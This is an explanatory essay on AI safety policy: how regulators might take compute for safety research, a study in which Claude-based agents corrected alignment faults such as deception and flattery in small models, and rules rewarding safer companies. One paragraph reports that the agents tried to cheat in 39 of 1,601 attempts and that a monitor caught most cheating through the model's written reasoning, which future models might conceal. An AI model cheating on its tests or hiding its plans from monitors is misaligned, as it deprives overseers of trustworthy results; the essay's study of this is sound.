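Companies that slow capability research will probably use the spare chips to serve more customers, unless the rule requires another use. In his paper on allocating compute, Gan asks where a regulator should get the compute for extra safety research in a single company that starts with 50 per cent of its compute on capability research, 5 per cent on safety and 45 per cent on serving customers. The regulator can reduce services to customers by at most about two months' worth and delay any level of capability by at most a year.

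Moving a percentage point of compute from capability research to safety lowers the cumulative hazard by 25 per cent more than moving it from customers, because slower research also gives safety knowledge more time to build up. But taking compute from research delays the end of the takeoff period by 0.11 months, so customers wait longer for the best model and for the chips that capability research will no longer need after the takeoff.

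To sacrifice the least, the regulator should take the extra safety compute from customers if they can use more than 63.5 per cent of compute after the takeoff, and otherwise from capability research. If capability research already uses more than 64 per cent at the start, the extra compute should come from there in either case.

Anthropic may be above that second threshold. Its filing for a stock market listing implies that paying customers accounted for at most 27 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. The remainder, at least 73 per cent, went to research, model development, internal use and free users, so the share for capability research could still be below 64 per cent. Gan's thresholds also depend heavily on an assumption about how quickly extra services lose value to customers.

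The timing of safety spending matters as much as its source. If customers bear the loss from a constant safety share of 14.8 per cent, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 per cent. For the same loss to customers, a company could spend about 26 per cent on safety during the first three tenths of the rise in capability and 5 per cent afterwards. That would lower the probability to 52.1 per cent, because early discoveries protect every later model.

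This conflicts with the AI Futures Project's plan to start with a low safety minimum and raise it later. A trial before the takeoff begins would largely resolve the conflict. The Project recommends such a trial, with a minimum of 5 to 20 per cent.

### Whether safety research needs stronger models

Extra compute for safety is of little use if researchers run out of things to learn from the models they have. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how much safety research current models can do themselves. They gave agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to correct in small open-weight models, including deception, flattery and giving in to requests designed to get round safeguards. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, trained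 the model for about half an hour on one chip, checked the score and tried again.

For all ten faults, the agents' leading method improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Human safety researchers, 28 in all, had proposed methods for seven of the faults, and on those the agents beat the best human method after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favors the agents, because the humans had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

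In another experiment, more directly relevant to a slowdown, Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, and the early version had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found training data that closed 65 per cent of the gap between the early version's score and a perfect one, compared with 72 per cent for Anthropic's full training.

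These results suggest that safety research would not stall immediately if companies stopped training stronger models. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, and Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic study, that the field has far more promising ideas than people to test them. Cheating may also be easier to catch in today's models than in future ones. The agents tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and Anthropic thinks its monitor caught most of the cheating because the model still reveals such plans in its written reasoning, but it warns that future models might not.

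But the agents could improve only what a test could measure. Chen and colleagues point out that some faults have no test because they are new or were too minor in weaker models, and that others may appear only when a model works for days. They also did not check whether the improvements survive further training. After a long halt, researchers could therefore be very good at correcting the faults of 2026 models but unprepared for those of the next generation. If development slowed instead of stopping, new faults would appear while researchers still had time to study them.

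The study only partly supports the fear of fewer approaches. The agents tended to settle on one method for each fault, and 98 per cent of their proposals against flattery used the same published technique. Yet their scores kept rising as the variety of ideas declined slightly, and starting five agents from five different human ideas did not help. When the researchers accepted only novel methods, the result was much better against power-seeking and worse against flattery in a simulated audit. Variety probably matters more for problems that nobody yet knows how to measure.

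### Rules that reward the safer company

A limit on pace can leave companies free to compete on safety, but they also need something to gain from it.

| Design | What a safer company gains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standards instead of uniform ones | Customers who value safety | Customers cannot see most of the danger |
| Prizes for solving safety problems | Money and recognition | Judges have to define the problem in advance |
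| Shared findings, separate teams | A better starting point for its own research | Its rivals gain as much from its discoveries |
| Faster permission for safer developers | Speed | Companies may persuade the assessors instead of reducing the danger |

A minimum standard is the easiest measure to introduce, but the German car makers already had one and agreed not to exceed it. A regulator would also have to forbid such agreements and publish each company's results, so that customers could see which ones did more than the standard required.

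Prizes attract people outside the frontier companies, and a government pays only for success. Suppose it offers $100 million for correcting a particular fault, and five equal teams each have a 20 per cent chance of finding a solution. If one successful team, chosen at random, takes the prize, each team's expected winnings are about $13 million, so it has reason to spend up to that much. The judges would need a hidden test like the one Chen and colleagues used, because teams could train for a public one. For a frontier company, $100 million is small compared with the value of leading the market, so prizes would do more to bring in new teams than to change the leaders' priorities.

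Sharing findings can make every team more productive. Chen and colleagues' agents closed 23.3 per cent of the safety gap when they could read one another's results on flattery and 17.1 per cent when they could not, though each figure comes from a single run. Anthropic has published the software behind the study so that other developers can use it on their own models.

A company that must give its discoveries away has less reason to make them, as the American car makers' patent agreement shows. The AI Futures Project relies on this effect to discourage capability research on compute reserved for safety, but the same effect could also discourage good safety research. One remedy is to let a company keep an ordinary discovery to itself for a few months, which would also give separate teams time to try different methods. Companies would still have to report dangerous flaws immediately.

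Letting safer companies go faster offers the reward that frontier companies want most. Suppose a company is allowed to create a risk of at most 1 per cent a month, and its risk is proportional to its speed. If it would create a 2 per cent risk at full speed, it has to go at half speed until it makes its methods twice as safe. The AI Futures Project expects such a limit to give companies a reason to adopt safer algorithms, even ones that are ten times less efficient. Once every company trusted the risk assessments, rivals might compete for the lowest risk even without a law, although a single defector could restart the race.

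The AI Futures Project concedes that a monthly limit does little to encourage research that becomes useful only years later. A company trying to win permission this month would put its best people on monitoring the current model rather than on understanding how to align a much more capable one. Requiring companies to publish a minimum amount of safety research could support some of that longer-term work, and prizes could reward the teams that did it well.
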